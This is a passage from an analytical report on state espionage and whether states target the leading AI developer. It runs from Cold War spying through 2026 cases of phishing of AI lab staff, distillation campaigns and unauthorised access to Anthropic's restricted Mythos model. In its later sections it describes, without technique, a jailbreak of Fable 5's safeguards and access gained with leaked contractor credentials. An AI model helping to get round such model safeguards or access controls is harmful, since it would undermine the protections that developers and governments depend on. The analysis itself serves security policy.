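The published study concludes that East German productivity, as a share of West Germany's, would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without the espionage. If East Germany stood at about 35 percent of the West German level in 1989, as the working paper's figures imply, it would otherwise have been at about 30 percent. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) adds that a one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of information narrowed an industry's productivity gap by 7.3 percentage points. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain, because the working paper's estimate of the total effect was less than half as large as the published one. Both versions find that espionage helped East Germany but still left it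 far behind.

East Germany also obtained this benefit cheaply. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the returns were roughly €10 billion a year. The department that collected the information had about 260 full-time staff at the end of 1988, and the last head of the foreign intelligence service put its annual operating budget at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. Even if the estimated return is ten times too high, few government programmes returned more relative to their cost.

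About two-thirds of the items concerned computers and electronics, because East Germany's leaders had decided in the 1970s to become a world power in computing. The Stasi targeted several companies, including IBM and Siemens, and had an informant at Texas Instruments. But electronics advanced quickly, and two decades of theft only slowed the rate at which East Germany fell behind. West German productivity in the industry was 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. The working paper estimates that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without espionage.

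Two more results in the working paper bear on AI. First, a few excellent items produced most of the benefit. Items that the Stasi's evaluators rated "very valuable" made up under 3 percent of the rated items but had by far the largest effect each. Surprisingly, items with a low rating also seemed to help somewhat. Second, espionage worked best in industries where East Germany was already close to the frontier, probably because engineers have to understand a stolen method before they can use it. The effect there was about three times as large as in the next-closest group, and there was no clear effect where the gap was widest. Spying also had a downside for East Germany, since industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents.

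### A leaked American budget

The Soviet and East German files record what states asked for and received. For how an agency divides its hacking effort among targets, there is evidence in a classified US intelligence budget that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. The Daily Herald's *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*, a reprint of a Washington Post story, reports that US services carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 and aimed nearly three-quarters of them at top-priority targets. Former officials said these targets included Iran, Russia, China, North Korea and nuclear proliferation.

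These figures are weaker evidence than they appear that a few targets get most of the effort. American doctrine defines an offensive operation as one that disrupts, manipulates or destroys data or machines, so the 231 operations exclude ordinary spying. About 170 of them, or three-quarters, were against top-priority targets, far more than the handful of operations that RAND puts in its highest class. "Top-priority" describes the country or problem an agency targets, so it doesn't indicate whether the best company in a field receives more attention than the second-best. The US Defense Department also said that it did not engage in economic espionage.

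The National Security Agency's GENIE programme, with a budget of $652 million and 1,870 staff, planted hidden software on foreign machines to spy on them. In 2011 it had active implants on 68,975 machines but made full use of only 8,448, or about one in eight, because people had to operate them. Getting in was evidently easier than finding staff to exploit the access. An agency in that position has good reason to break into several competing companies, leave the implants idle, and assign its scarce operators to whichever company turns out to matter. The NSA was already replacing some of this work with an automated system that could manage millions of implants, which would reduce the need to choose between companies.

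### Vaccine developers in 2020

The race for a COVID-19 vaccine comes closest to a contest among near-peers. Many companies were testing vaccines at once, nobody knew which would work, and every government wanted one. In July 2020, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in *APT29 targets COVID-19 vaccine development* (2020) that a Russian group had targeted vaccine organisations in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom throughout the year. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets* (2020) records that the hackers wanted to speed up Russia's own vaccine, not sabotage anyone else's. Also in July 2020, US prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers, alleging they had looked for weaknesses in vaccine developers' networks.

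Microsoft's *Cyberattacks targeting health care must stop* (2020) reported that by November, one Russian and two North Korean groups had targeted seven companies in Canada, France, India, South Korea and the United States, most of which had vaccines in clinical trials. Reuters' *North Korea-linked hackers targeted J&J, Novavax in hunt for COVID research* (2020) reported that suspected North Korean hackers had tried to break into at least nine health organisations since September. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of companies involved in vaccine development* (2020) names six: Johnson & Johnson, Novavax, AstraZeneca and the South Korean companies Genexine, Shin Poong and Celltrion. A South Korean lawmaker later said Pfizer had also been targeted, according to the South China Morning Post's *North Korean hackers tried to steal Pfizer vaccine data*.

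These counts overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. North Korea alone still approached at least nine organisations, as one would expect if it couldn't predict which vaccine would work. The Korean companies on the list were not the favourites in the vaccine race, but North Korean hackers may have found them easier to approach because they shared a language.

The attempts that became public also took little effort. The North Koreans sent fake job offers or posed as World Health Organization officials, while one Russian group tried huge numbers of passwords. Microsoft's products blocked most of the attacks the company detected, and officials described the earlier Russian campaign as not hugely successful. The states may also have run more careful operations that nobody detected. There is no public evidence that a stolen design affected the vaccine race. Russia approved its own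 vaccine in August 2020, barely a month after the British warning, and North Korea would have had trouble manufacturing a modern vaccine even with the complete recipe.

Spies thus targeted companies that were each only one of many plausible winners, although the number of contenders may have kept the effort against each one small. This fits only part of claim (c). The companies were safer because losing one design would not have decided the race, but almost any of them could expect an attempt.

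### ASML and TSMC

Two companies hold comparable positions in chip-making today. ASML, in the Netherlands, is a sole leader in the strict sense because it is the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to make most of the world's leading-edge chips, but it has runners-up in Samsung and Intel.

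The known thefts from ASML mostly involve insiders. Employees of its American subsidiary took chip-patterning software to the start-up XTAL, and a California jury found in ASML's favour in 2018. Newspapers suggested that the Chinese state was behind it, but ASML's chief executive rejected the idea of a national conspiracy. In early 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken technical data. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison for passing on files from ASML and from NXP, another Dutch chip company with many competitors.

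TSMC twice accused SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, of using its trade secrets, and SMIC agreed to pay settlements in 2005 and 2009. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced. According to the prosecutors, the information was meant to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment supplier that wanted more of TSMC's orders. A sole or near-sole leader evidently attracts suppliers and competitors as well as spies, so it would be a mistake to count every theft from it as state effort.

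State-linked hackers have targeted a wider range of companies. In 2020 the Taiwanese security firm CyCraft described a campaign, which it linked to China, against at least seven Taiwanese chip companies. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that Chinese hackers had spent more than two years inside NXP's network. In 2025 the security firm Proofpoint found three China-aligned groups sending deceptive emails to Taiwanese chip designers, manufacturers and suppliers. These campaigns look more like the vaccine intrusions than like an all-out operation against a single leader.

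The largest known effort targeting ASML's technology is an attempt to rebuild it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret Chinese government programme had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. By then China would have spent many years trying to build a machine whose general principles are public.

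This effort supports claim (a), since no other toolmaker seems to have prompted a programme on this scale. However, the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. If China could buy the machines, it would have far less reason to hire away the people who build them. Being the only supplier therefore matters most when the supplier or its government refuses to sell.

### Leaders, equals and things that fit in a file

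None of these cases provides the before-and-after comparison needed for claim (a). The atomic bomb comes closest, because British and American research was roughly even in 1941 and only the United States had the bomb in 1945. But Soviet spies were active in both countries when their research was even, and the defections of 1945 make it impossible to isolate the effect of the American lead.

A state's need for a technology seems to explain its espionage effort better than the number of leaders does. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb, East Germany wanted computers and nearly everyone wanted a vaccine, and each spied on whoever had useful pieces. The number of leaders affected states' methods more than their level of effort. When many companies were equally useful, states tried low-effort methods on many of them or asked each for a little. When only one project or supplier had what they wanted,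 they relied on well-placed people, sometimes for years. Detection may account for some of this difference, because a company's security team notices a fake job offer sooner than it notices a trusted insider like Klaus Fuchs.

The thefts also helped followers far more than they hurt leaders. Even the atomic spies, the most successful, brought the Soviet Union to parity only a year or two sooner and did not put it ahead. This fits the earlier argument that a stolen model usually lets a thief catch up. History offers little support for claim (b), because none of these records shows how quickly a leader's security improved relative to the effort against it. Extraordinary secrecy at Los Alamos failed to stop at least four spies, but they were there before the American lead became visible.

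Model weights differ from most of these targets because a thief needs only software and chips to use them. A stolen drawing of a lithography mirror is useless to a company that can't polish one, and much of what ASML and TSMC know exists only in the habits of their engineers and suppliers. The finding from East Germany that the thief benefits most when it is close behind should therefore apply only weakly to weights. A state with many chips but few good AI researchers could gain a great deal from one successful theft.

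In this respect weights resemble the silkworm eggs, a small package that could grow into a whole industry. The thief would need computing power to use them, much as a bomb design required uranium. But weights may become obsolete within a year, unlike silkworms. The bomb design that Fuchs passed on in 1945 was still worth testing in 1949, while a frontier model stolen in 2026 would be of little use by 2030, which again favours long-term access to a developer over a single raid.

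Algorithmic secrets are closer to chip-making know-how, because only a thief with skilled researchers can use them. A state just behind the frontier should therefore gain more from them than one far behind. China, unlike most other states, has such researchers. The long Soviet and East German practice of collecting a little from every strong company may thus be a better guide to what China would want from American developers than a single theft of bomb secrets.

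## Recorded state targeting of AI developers

The public record of espionage against AI developers since 2024 consists of court cases, reports from security companies, press interviews and the developers' own disclosures. The record is short, no archives have opened yet, and some of the cases are still in court. But it includes enough targets to ask whether states concentrate on whichever developer is most capable.

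### Known intrusions and approaches to staff

The table lists the known incidents that involved particular people or companies. The last column rates the evidence that a state was behind each one.

| When | Target | Suspected state | Method | Outcome | Evidence of a state's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | Google | China | engineer copied internal documents | conviction in January 2026 | strong that China would benefit, weaker that it directed the theft |
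| May 2024 | staff of a US AI organisation, probably OpenAI | China | deceptive emails | failed, according to OpenAI | moderate |
| From February 2026 | AI policy experts | China | emails in other people's names | unknown | moderate |
| 2026 | a Google engineer | unknown | approach by a stranger | engineer reported it | weak |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Saudi Arabia | hidden audio recorder | not-guilty plea, case open | weak so far |
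| Public in November 2026 | Nvidia's chief executive | China | personal relationship | no known loss of secrets | disputed |
| Charges in November 2026 | staff of a company, apparently Palantir | Russia | surveillance of employees | case open | detailed, but untested in court |

Of the recorded incidents, the 2024 emails best fit claim (a), that a sole leader draws extra effort. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reported that, according to the security company Proofpoint, a Chinese-speaking group had emailed fewer than ten people connected with one leading American AI organisation. The emails could have installed malware. That October, OpenAI disclosed that a suspected China-based group had sent malicious emails to its staff without success, so OpenAI was probably the organisation Proofpoint meant. Many people considered OpenAI the leading developer at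 the time. Choosing so few targets takes some research, but the group used a free email account, which hardly suggests a top-priority operation.

The only conviction came in January 2026, when a San Francisco jury found the former Google engineer Linwei Ding guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times. Ding took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure between May 2022 and April 2023. Google did not have the best language model in the last months of that period, but it designed its own AI chips and ran them on a scale that few companies could match. A company can evidently be worth stealing from for one thing it does well, even when another company has the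 better model.

Under American law, a theft is economic espionage if the thief intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government. The verdict therefore doesn't show that Chinese intelligence recruited Ding or paid for anything. A state spends almost no effort when an employee steals on his own initiative, so the case is much better evidence of a theft for China's benefit than of Chinese intrusion effort.

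OpenAI's most serious known case also involves an insider. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder on 30 September 2026, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a television in an executive conference room. Meetings there often covered OpenAI's research, technical progress and dealings with the government. Prosecutors accuse a Saudi engineer of installing it. He had worked at the company since July 2025 and was not authorized to attend those meetings.

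The evidence of a link to the Saudi state is circumstantial. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that the FBI arrested the engineer days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia, and that prosecutors allege he had contact with a member of the royal family. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) adds an allegation that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets the engineer's wife and infant son used to leave the country. But the engineer has pleaded not guilty to a single count of intercepting conversations, and prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government. His lawyer says prosecutors have acknowledged finding no new evidence that he did so or stole trade secrets. Investigators still don't know what he intended to do with hundreds of audio files on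 his computer.

If a state did plan the recording, it wanted OpenAI's plans and methods, since a microphone can't capture model weights. The equipment was very cheap. RAND's workshop participants had worried about this kind of leak.

The approach to a Google engineer is harder to assess. According to IANS, a woman met him at a New York gym, claimed to be from a small town near where he grew up and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her, and Google's security team later told him she was most likely a spy. A member of that team estimated that suspected approaches had nearly doubled in a year. Some of the increase may reflect more reporting, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave staff new advice in 2026 about the danger from strangers, and recently warned staff are more likely to notice and report an approach.

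Some of the best-known cases of 2026 involved companies other than frontier developers, such as Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that US officials believe China's Ministry of State Security had recruited a woman with whom Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had an affair. China denies any espionage, Nvidia's board does not think the company lost secrets, and Huang told House committee leaders that he did not believe she was a spy.

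US prosecutors charged a Russian national in November with spying on employees of a company that is apparently Palantir, which makes defence software, as Martin reports in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (2026). He allegedly compiled files on employees and their families, photographed laptop screens at cafés and followed one woman for nearly 30 miles. Ukraine uses Palantir's software in its war with Russia, which explains the choice of target better than Palantir's standing in AI would.

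Suspected Chinese hackers have also targeted people who have no access to models. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, describes a group that posed as a senior Anthropic employee in February 2026 and asked a think tank analyst to comment on the military use of Claude. From July, the group posed as a former White House official and a former State Department economist. Proofpoint found fewer than ten targets and concluded that the group wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy, not to steal technology. Counting this campaign as an attack on Anthropic would be wrong, since the hackers only impersonated its employee.

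Proofpoint linked that group to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets, though China has repeatedly denied American hacking allegations. Such attributions may be getting harder. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) warns that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because AI has improved every kind of attacker's tools. By then, the company had seen every class of attacker it investigated use the largely autonomous methods of the 2025 campaign, which targeted about thirty organisations. A skilled break-in at an AI developer is therefore weaker evidence of a state's involvement, and of a large budget, than it was in 2024.

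### What the companies disclose

Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dates from 26 October. In a later version, quoted in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), the company told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of this. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees after they joined.

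Anthropic has already had false applicants, whereas pressure on its employees is only a possibility. The distinction matters because lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so they have good reason to list every danger they can think of but much less reason to report an attack that never took place. A false applicant isn't necessarily a spy, though. North Korea has placed many remote workers in Western companies largely to collect their wages.

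Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, finds the same difference in what Anthropic says about its models in its prospectus. The company states that third parties have tried to copy or extract them, including through systematic queries (distillation), but it describes state-sponsored theft of the weights, which it calls high-value targets, only as a risk. Private companies don't have to publish a prospectus, so Anthropic's disclosure doesn't mean it faces more false applicants than other developers.

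Hiring gives a rough idea of how much danger the companies themselves perceive. Ma cites data from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs on counterintelligence jobs, meaning jobs that protect a company from spies:

| Company | Hires in 2024 | Hires in 2025 | Hires in 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

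Anthropic hired 50% more people than OpenAI in 2026, but both companies hired about 2.4 times as many as the year before. If Anthropic's lead in the spring had brought it much more pressure than its rivals faced, one might expect its hiring to have grown faster than OpenAI's. However, hiring also depends on budget and on who is available, and a former Secret Service agent told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeded supply.

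A Financial Times investigation in November described similar precautions at companies with quite different positions in the AI race. According to Constantin's account, OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, and Anthropic had recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Meta kept its main AI laboratory in a building that other staff could not enter, and even senior vice-presidents needed prior approval to visit. Gul describes the frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which leaves out Meta, but Meta's managers evidently think a company can attract spies even if it isn't in the lead.

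### Copying by Chinese AI companies

Distillation provides the best available count of attempts against different developers because the copier has to use the developer's service. The developer can count the accounts and requests, see which model they were for, and notice when the traffic moves. Nobody has comparable data on break-ins.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which disclosed in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for over 150,000, or about 1 percent of the total.

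Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to that model. This is the clearest evidence that copiers pursue the best model they can get, but the move was from one Anthropic model to another. It does not show how quickly MiniMax would have left for OpenAI if OpenAI had released a better model. If MiniMax had left, Anthropic would have seen only a drop in traffic.

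Copying on this scale is cheap for a company. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, at a price of $15 per million tokens, the resulting 32 billion tokens would cost $480,000. Both assumptions are rough, and long coding sessions would cost more, but that sum is below RAND's $1 million ceiling for an OC3 operation and about a two-thousandth of the ceiling for a top-priority one. A company can therefore afford to copy from several developers at once, whereas an intelligence service with a few elite teams has to choose among them.

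In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI reported that Chinese companies used several American models. According to the agencies, the companies tried to extract the best capabilities of each model and spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection. The next table counts the American models and tools that the agencies list for five of the six accused companies.

| Chinese company | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (GPT) | Google (Gemini) | xAI (Grok) |
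|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Moonshot | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| StepFun | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 9 | 2 |

The sixth company, Z.AI, had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026 and had also used Claude Opus. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore appear as targets about equally often, Google about half as often and xAI hardly at all. Copiers seem to favour the two developers with the strongest models for coding and agents, and to spend little time on a developer that offers nothing the others lack. If one company had been far ahead in everything, it would probably have made up more of the list.

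These totals are a crude measure, because a company that sells its models under many names gets more entries. For example, the agencies list both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, two names for one Google model. They also give the volume of requests, which is in the millions, only for all the American developers combined, so one of Moonshot's 18 entries could represent a few hundred requests or a few million.

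Some of the details are also doubtful. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list for DeepSeek include OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Neither could have helped train the original R1, which came out in January 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, although OpenAI had released it as an open-weight model. MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own programming, which breaks Anthropic's rules on access from China but isn't necessarily distillation.

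Despite these errors, the agencies are probably right about the main pattern, because Anthropic had reported much the same from its own logs. Moonshot's alleged use of Claude Fable 5 is consistent with MiniMax's quick change of target. Fable 5 was one of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026, and in July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which it had allegedly trained partly on Fable 5's outputs.

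China disputes that any of this is improper. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials, in talks with the United States in July, had defended distillation as a standard industry technique. The American agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate but object to its scale, secrecy and breach of the developers' terms. The two sides differ more sharply on how much distillation matters. The advisory calls it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and one American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason for the shrinking gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

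### Why spies may choose differently from copiers

Companies that distil models can copy only what a developer sells, but intelligence services may care most about what it keeps private. If a sole leader withholds its best model, no one can distil it, and the reason to break in grows. A low count of distillation attempts could then indicate a higher risk of intrusion.

Copiers can also change targets within a day, as MiniMax did, and lose little if they choose badly. An intelligence service recruiting an employee, by contrast, has to guess years ahead which company will be worth the effort.

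Their aims also differ. The American agencies say Alibaba used American models to improve customer service dialogues and the creation of images and characters, and DeepSeek used them for legal work and creative writing. A military intelligence service has little use for these abilities. Several of the companies also wanted software engineering ability, which is more relevant to such a service because it helps with finding software flaws. The agencies do not claim that the Chinese government chose the targets.

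A developer that blocks copying well should record fewer copying requests over time. But blocking also makes a break-in more valuable, so a drop in requests would not be a reason to expect less espionage.

The comparison mainly shows that Chinese users find several American developers worth copying even when those developers are close in overall ability. They want a coding skill from one and a way of reasoning from another. An intelligence service collecting training methods might likewise spread its effort across all these developers, much as Soviet requests named many American defence contractors.

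### Confirmed thefts of model weights

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and there still appear to have been none a year later. The first table includes no such theft. Ding took documents, and the recorder at OpenAI could capture only speech. The suspected Chinese access to Anthropic's Mythos is not a confirmed theft of weights either.

Weights have leaked in other ways. In January 2024 someone posted an older model from the French developer Mistral online, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The leak became public because the person published the files, which an intelligence service would have no reason to do.

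A public count of zero thefts therefore rules out very little. Suppose states had stolen weights from three companies since 2024 and each theft had a 20 percent chance of becoming public by now. The chance that all three would still be secret is about 51 percent. Someone who had expected several thefts should therefore become only slightly less confident. Harris and Harris cite insiders who described regular thefts of weights, and the public count could be zero whether or not that account is right.

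### Whether the effort follows the leader

Four of the recorded cases involve frontier developers' own staff or offices, two probably at OpenAI and two at Google. Anthropic has no dated case of its own, although it acknowledges false job applicants. Four cases are too few to reveal a favourite. If three developers each drew a third of all attempts, the chance that any given one would account for no more than two of four recorded cases is 89 percent. If one of them drew half of all attempts, its chance would still be 69 percent. So the record would probably look much the same whether or not states had a clear favourite. (This assumes that every attempt is equally likely to become public, which is certainly false.)

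The number of recorded cases depends heavily on who is investigating. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the US Justice and Commerce Departments created in 2023 to fight technology theft, had charged 25 cases by the end of 2024. The Trump administration later disbanded it, according to IANS, although the Justice Department announced a different task force for advanced AI in November 2026. A drop in prosecutions in the years between would not have shown that spying had declined. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026).

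Reports of suspicious contacts can fall while identified incidents rise, as happened in the US defence industry. The agency that protects companies with access to classified information received about 32,000 reports in one year and just over 22,000 in the next. Over the same period, the number of incidents it identified as foreign attempts to obtain sensitive information or technology rose from more than 2,700 to about 2,900. Judged by reports alone, the threat would have appeared to shrink. These figures cover contractors and universities rather than AI developers, but the same problem would affect a comparison between an AI company that encourages its staff to report strangers and one that doesn't.

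Publicity could also make state targeting look more concentrated on a leader than it is, because journalists, security researchers and the FBI pay most attention to the best-known companies. When the US Department of Justice announced the arrest at OpenAI, the FBI's director called protecting American superintelligence technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. A similar recorder in a small developer's office might never have reached the national news. Even with this bias, the public cases do not cluster on one developer. This is modest evidence against an extreme version of claim (a), in which states put nearly all their visible effort into the company with the best model.

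The record contains more evidence about near-peers. The Times found that spies were approaching America's leading AI companies more often and more aggressively, and named Russia and Persian Gulf states as well as China. For much of that time, several developers were near-peers. Foreign services have evidently targeted OpenAI and Google even though both had peers, so claim (c) can't mean that near-peers escape attention. Each may still get less attention than a sole leader would.

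Public evidence doesn't show whether states put more effort into targeting the leading developer than the others. Most of the known cases required few resources, such as a few emails, a recorder, or a conversation at a gym. Operations that require more resources rarely become public, as RAND's experts warned. If a state assigned its best people to one developer in 2026 and made only simple attempts against the rest, outsiders would see the simple attempts and perhaps nothing at the main target.

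## The Mythos episode of 2026 as a case study

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had a model that was better at attacking software than anything its rivals had released, and it refused to sell the model to the public. This episode is the closest example of a sole leader in a field that matters to states. Because it has a known starting date, one could in principle compare how hard states tried to break into Anthropic's systems before and after.

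### A strong model with few users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The model could also write exploits, code that uses a flaw to break in. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

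The model gained this ability through general improvements in coding and reasoning, not because Anthropic trained it specifically for this. Any rival that made similar improvements could therefore expect to gain it too.

Outsiders could check little of this at first. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details and published only digital fingerprints that would let it prove later that it had known about them. AISI's independent test, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

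Anthropic offered the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. It called this programme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. By late April, the National Security Agency and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, also had access, and the Treasury was trying to get it.

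This restricted release increased what a foreign state could gain from a break-in, because the state couldn't rent or distil the model. Anthropic shared reports of the unrepaired flaws with outside contractors and the developers who had to fix them, so a spy could have obtained part of what made Mythos valuable without stealing its weights.

### The unauthorised access in April

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that, despite the restrictions, a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on one anonymous source, but the source provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

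SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and had login credentials. The group reportedly combined these with information from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI, and guessed where Anthropic had put the model. Bloomberg's source also claimed the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no indication that its own systems were affected.

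In this account, the group could send requests to the model, but nobody stole the weights. Anthropic still held the only known copy and could cut off the group's access. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks so as not to attract attention.

For claim (a), that a sole leader draws extra state effort, the incident is evidence about the opportunity for intrusion, not about how much effort states made. A few hobbyists got in with almost no effort, and nothing suggests that a government was involved. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, concluded that if a random forum had got in, China must have done so already. His conclusion is speculative but reasonable as far as it goes, because a capable intelligence service could have done what the hobbyists did and would have been less likely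 to demonstrate its access to a journalist.

Lindner also thought that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. A model that only one company has can therefore be easier to reach than expected if that company shares it with many partners. That spring, Anthropic had also mistakenly left details of the unannounced model in a publicly accessible database, where Fortune found them. In late March it accidentally published nearly 2,000 source code files from Claude Code, its programming tool.

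### The export controls in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a successor model. Mythos 5 had few safeguards and went to trusted Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable both models for all users. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

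The next day, Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor (*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*) that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The claim came from one anonymous person familiar with the matter. Albergotti could not establish which organisation it was, how it had got in, or how the White House had found out.

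If the group reached Mythos through a Glasswing partner or a supplier, this could be a real case of state intrusion against a sole leader, but if it only typed clever requests into Fable 5, which was on public sale, there was no break-in. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, understood Semafor to mean that the group had used a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that Amazon had discovered. Albergotti's article, as updated on 13 June, does not make that connection. A group using that jailbreak would have had to act quickly, since Fable 5 had been public for only three days.

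The White House's public explanation did not mention China. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to cooperate and had used export controls as a last resort.

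Anthropic disputed most of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The statement described the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws it exposed as minor, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not previously heard of any national security threat. A spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access in these conversations.

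Both sides could be telling the truth about China, because a government may have intelligence that it doesn't share with the company involved. But the administration had other reasons to be hard on Anthropic. The two were already in court over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, though Sacks denied that this dispute played a part. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the disputed ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. The order shows that Washington was worried, but it is weak evidence that a Chinese group had gained access.

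The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to Amazon's research and does not mention a China-linked group. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and promised the government earlier access to future models and advance copies of its threat reports. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the settlement.

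The treatment of OpenAI may be the most informative part of the June events. In mid-June, an administration official said other models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. Within two weeks, the administration had asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, as *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reported. American officials thus reacted to a level of ability and extended their caution to the next developer that seemed to reach it. If foreign intelligence services think the same way, a sole leader remains a target when a rival catches up but loses its special status.

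### How far ahead Mythos was

AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, soon challenged the idea that only Mythos could do this work. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Fort, describes how AISLE isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight detected the best-known flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system, including the smallest, which cost 11 cents per million tokens. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one model reconstructed the full explanation, while another classified the code as safe.

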